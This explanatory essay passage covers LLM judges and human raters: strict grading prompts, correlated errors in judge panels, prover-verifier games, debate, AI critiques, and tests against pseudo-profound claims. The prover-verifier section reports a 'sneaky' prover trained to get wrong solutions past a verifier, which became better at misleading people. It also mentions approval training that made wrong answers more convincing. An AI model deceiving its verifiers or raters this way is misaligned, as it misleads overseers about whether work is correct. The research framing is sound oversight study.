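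Habibullah's group had human marks to check the models' grades against. In its strict prompt, the group told the grader to award the minimum defensible score and added "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". The two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. Under the strict prompt, 14 of 17 open models were off by at least eight points on average, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The leading commercial models made smaller errors, but they also became less accurate. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

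The word "harsh" caused little of the problem. When the researchers replaced it with "fair" and kept the other two sentences, one model still graded nobody. Some models followed the ban on partial credit even though the marking scheme awarded it.

On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same prompt made ten of the open models worse and seven better. Most models had been too generous on this exam, so becoming stricter brought some of them closer to the human marks. In signal detection terms, the prompt mainly shifts response bias. It corrects a judge whose excess generosity is about equal to the strictness the prompt adds, but a developer can't know how generous the judge is without some human marks.

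Those marks were more useful as training data. The researchers further trained five small models on about 3,900 graded examples from the two exams. All five then did at least as well as a human grader on both exams, and harsh instructions changed their average error by no more than 0.32 points.

### Panels of judges

Developers also combine the verdicts of several judges, hoping that one judge's mistakes will cancel another's. Whether they do depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that judge j gives answer i the score

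sᵢⱼ = qᵢ + b xᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where q is the answer's quality, x is how much of some style cue it has, b is a bias towards that cue that all the judges share, and e is the judge's own error. If these errors are independent and average zero, the mean score from k judges is

s̄ᵢ = qᵢ + b xᵢ + (1/k) Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

The variance of the last term is σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, so it shrinks as the panel grows. The term b xᵢ doesn't depend on k, so a panel of a thousand judges has the same shared bias as a single judge.

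A larger panel can even favor the worse answer more often. Let b be 0.5, and compare a plain answer with an ornate one that has one more unit of the cue. Suppose the errors give the difference between one judge's two scores a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often the panel's average would favor the plain answer, which is better in both rows.

| Plain answer's true lead | One judge | Nine judges | 100 judges |
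|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 27% | 2% |

In the second row, the shared bias is larger than the difference in quality. A single judge still gets the answer right fairly often by luck, but averaging several judges makes that less likely because it cancels out their random errors.

Real panels share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of statements were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

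n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here φ is the average correlation. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so even a very large panel of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

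On another set of items, the panel's best member scored 84.2% and the full panel 77.7%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that the median of three AI judges never beat the most accurate one and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Both comparisons favor the single judge because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. In Kohli's study, the best judge was a Qwen model on one set and a Claude model on the other. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may still want a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

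Errors that judges share can come from the reference answers rather than the models. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that if a list of reference answers leaves out a correct one, every judge that relies on the list will score that answer too low, and their average score will be too low as well.

Another way to combine judges is to let a minority reject an answer. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* proposes this because its judges approved more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones, and majority voting barely helped. If three judges had exactly those rates, erred independently, and could each reject an output alone, they would catch 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the wrong outputs. They would also reject 1 − 0.96³, or 12%, of the correct ones, compared with 4% for one judge. If the judges tended to miss the same errors, they would catch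 fewer wrong outputs than this.

### Answers that people can check

People don't have a reference solution for every answer they rate, so some researchers have tried to make the answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model could verify. The weaker model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The stronger model was rewarded as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that it accepted. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, which exposed the verifier to new kinds of deception.

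The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time, who had taken no part in the training, also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so training also produced a model that was better at misleading people. Making solutions clearer also sacrificed some accuracy, since the helpful prover didn't become as accurate as a model trained only to get the right answer.

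This is nearly the reverse of the experiment by Wen's group, in which training for approval made wrong answers more convincing. The main difference is that Kirchner's group knew the right answers, so it could withhold reward from convincing mistakes. The method is harder to apply to advice or essays, where developers have no answer key.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one argument for each side didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results with longer debates about stories that the judges couldn't read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were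 genuine, so the judges had some facts that didn't depend on how well either side argued.

AI-written critiques give a rater a list of possible faults. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that a model trained to criticize computer code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also flagged bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. People working with the model flagged fewer false bugs than the model alone and caught about as many real ones.

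Debates and critiques both work by pointing the rater to something they can check, such as a line in a story or program. Researchers have tested them on wrong answers much more than on empty ones. An opposing debater could ask what an empty sentence means, and an honest critic could say that it means nothing, but a rater who already found the sentence deep might not be persuaded.

### Asking readers to think harder

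Reflective people rate empty sentences lower, so prompting everyone to reflect might help. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes experiments by Littrell, Ethan Meyers and Jonathan Fugelsang. Participants rated statements, explained in writing what the statements meant and why they had given those ratings, and then rated the statements again.

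| Experiment | Participants | Statements | Effect of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | Pseudo-profound | Lower ratings |
| 2a | 143 | Pseudo-profound | Lower ratings |
| 2b | 138 | Fake scientific | None |
| 3a and 3b | 130 and 112 | Fake news headlines | None |

Ratings might have fallen partly because people took a second look or suspected that the experimenters wanted lower ratings, but either should have lowered ratings of the scientific nonsense too, and those didn't fall. Littrell's explanation is that thinking helps only when a reader knows enough to notice a problem. Readers who try to explain an empty sentence may discover that they can't, but if they can't explain a fake law of physics, they may just conclude that they don't know physics.

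Half of the participants saw the statements attributed to respected sources. Even after participants had thought about the statements, some scientific nonsense attributed to a famous scientist was nearly as convincing as an unattributed true statement. Asking raters to explain their verdicts may therefore protect them from pseudo-profound statements in everyday language but leave them vulnerable to nonsense that uses technical terms.

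Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, tried to make people think harder by using a hard-to-read font. In their first study, 135 people rated 60 empty sentences, half in an ordinary font and half in an ornate script. The average rating, which combined how profound, meaningful, believable and understandable the sentences seemed, was 4.84 for the ordinary font and 4.66 for the script. A study using paragraphs of random academic prose and a repeat of the first study with 250 people also found drops of less than 0.2 points.

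This effect is too small to be much use in practice. These three studies also used only meaningless text, so readers may have been giving lower ratings to anything hard to read, as Oppenheimer's students did with an essay in italics. A hard-to-read font also doesn't reliably make people reason better. Tracy's group cites a large replication attempt on the Cognitive Reflection Test that found no such effect.

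### A test for unclear claims

Cohen's idea of text that nobody can make clear, together with Brown's trick of adding "not", suggests a short test for an impressive sentence:

1. Restate the claim in plain words, without using the impressive ones.
2. Negate the restatement, and ask whether a sensible person could believe the result.
3. Say what would be different if the claim were false.

"A wet person does not fear the rain" is one of the quotations that Pennycook and colleagues used. In plain words, it means that someone who has already suffered the worst of a harm has nothing more to fear from it. The negation, that such people go on fearing it, is a sensible view. If the aphorism were false, people who had lost all their savings in a crash would dread the next crash as much as people who still had money to lose. Some of them surely do, so the aphorism may be wrong about them, but it passes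 the test because it makes a claim that could be wrong.

"Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity" does not have one clear meaning. One reader might restate it as "healthy people finish more of their creative projects", and another as "ideas feel more vivid when you are well". Both restatements are clear and have sensible negations, but nothing in the sentence favors either. If a survey found that ill novelists finish just as many books as healthy ones, an admirer of the sentence could drop the first restatement and keep the sentence, because the finding would count only against that reader's interpretation.

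The test would wrongly condemn good poetry, which Cohen exempted, so it is only suitable for text that is supposed to inform somebody.

Technical writing outside a rater's field is a more serious difficulty. "Every bounded sequence in a reflexive Banach space has a weakly convergent subsequence" is a standard theorem, but most people couldn't restate it. A rater who can't restate a technical sentence should ask someone in the field rather than mark it as empty. If the only experts are admirers of the same obscure author, the rater could ask several of them to restate the sentence separately and see whether their answers match.

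The test can also fail because someone determined enough can find a meaning in anything, and a language model can produce a plausible restatement of almost any sentence in seconds. Comparing restatements from separate sessions would help, but copies of one model might agree because they tend to interpret sentences the same way.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on raters. Littrell's experiments come closest. Participants had to explain what each statement meant, and the results suggest that this first step helps somewhat on its own. It would help less with the typical weak AI answer, which is vague rather than meaningless. For example, "Exercise supports health" is easy to restate and negate, and it would pass all three steps while telling the user nothing new.
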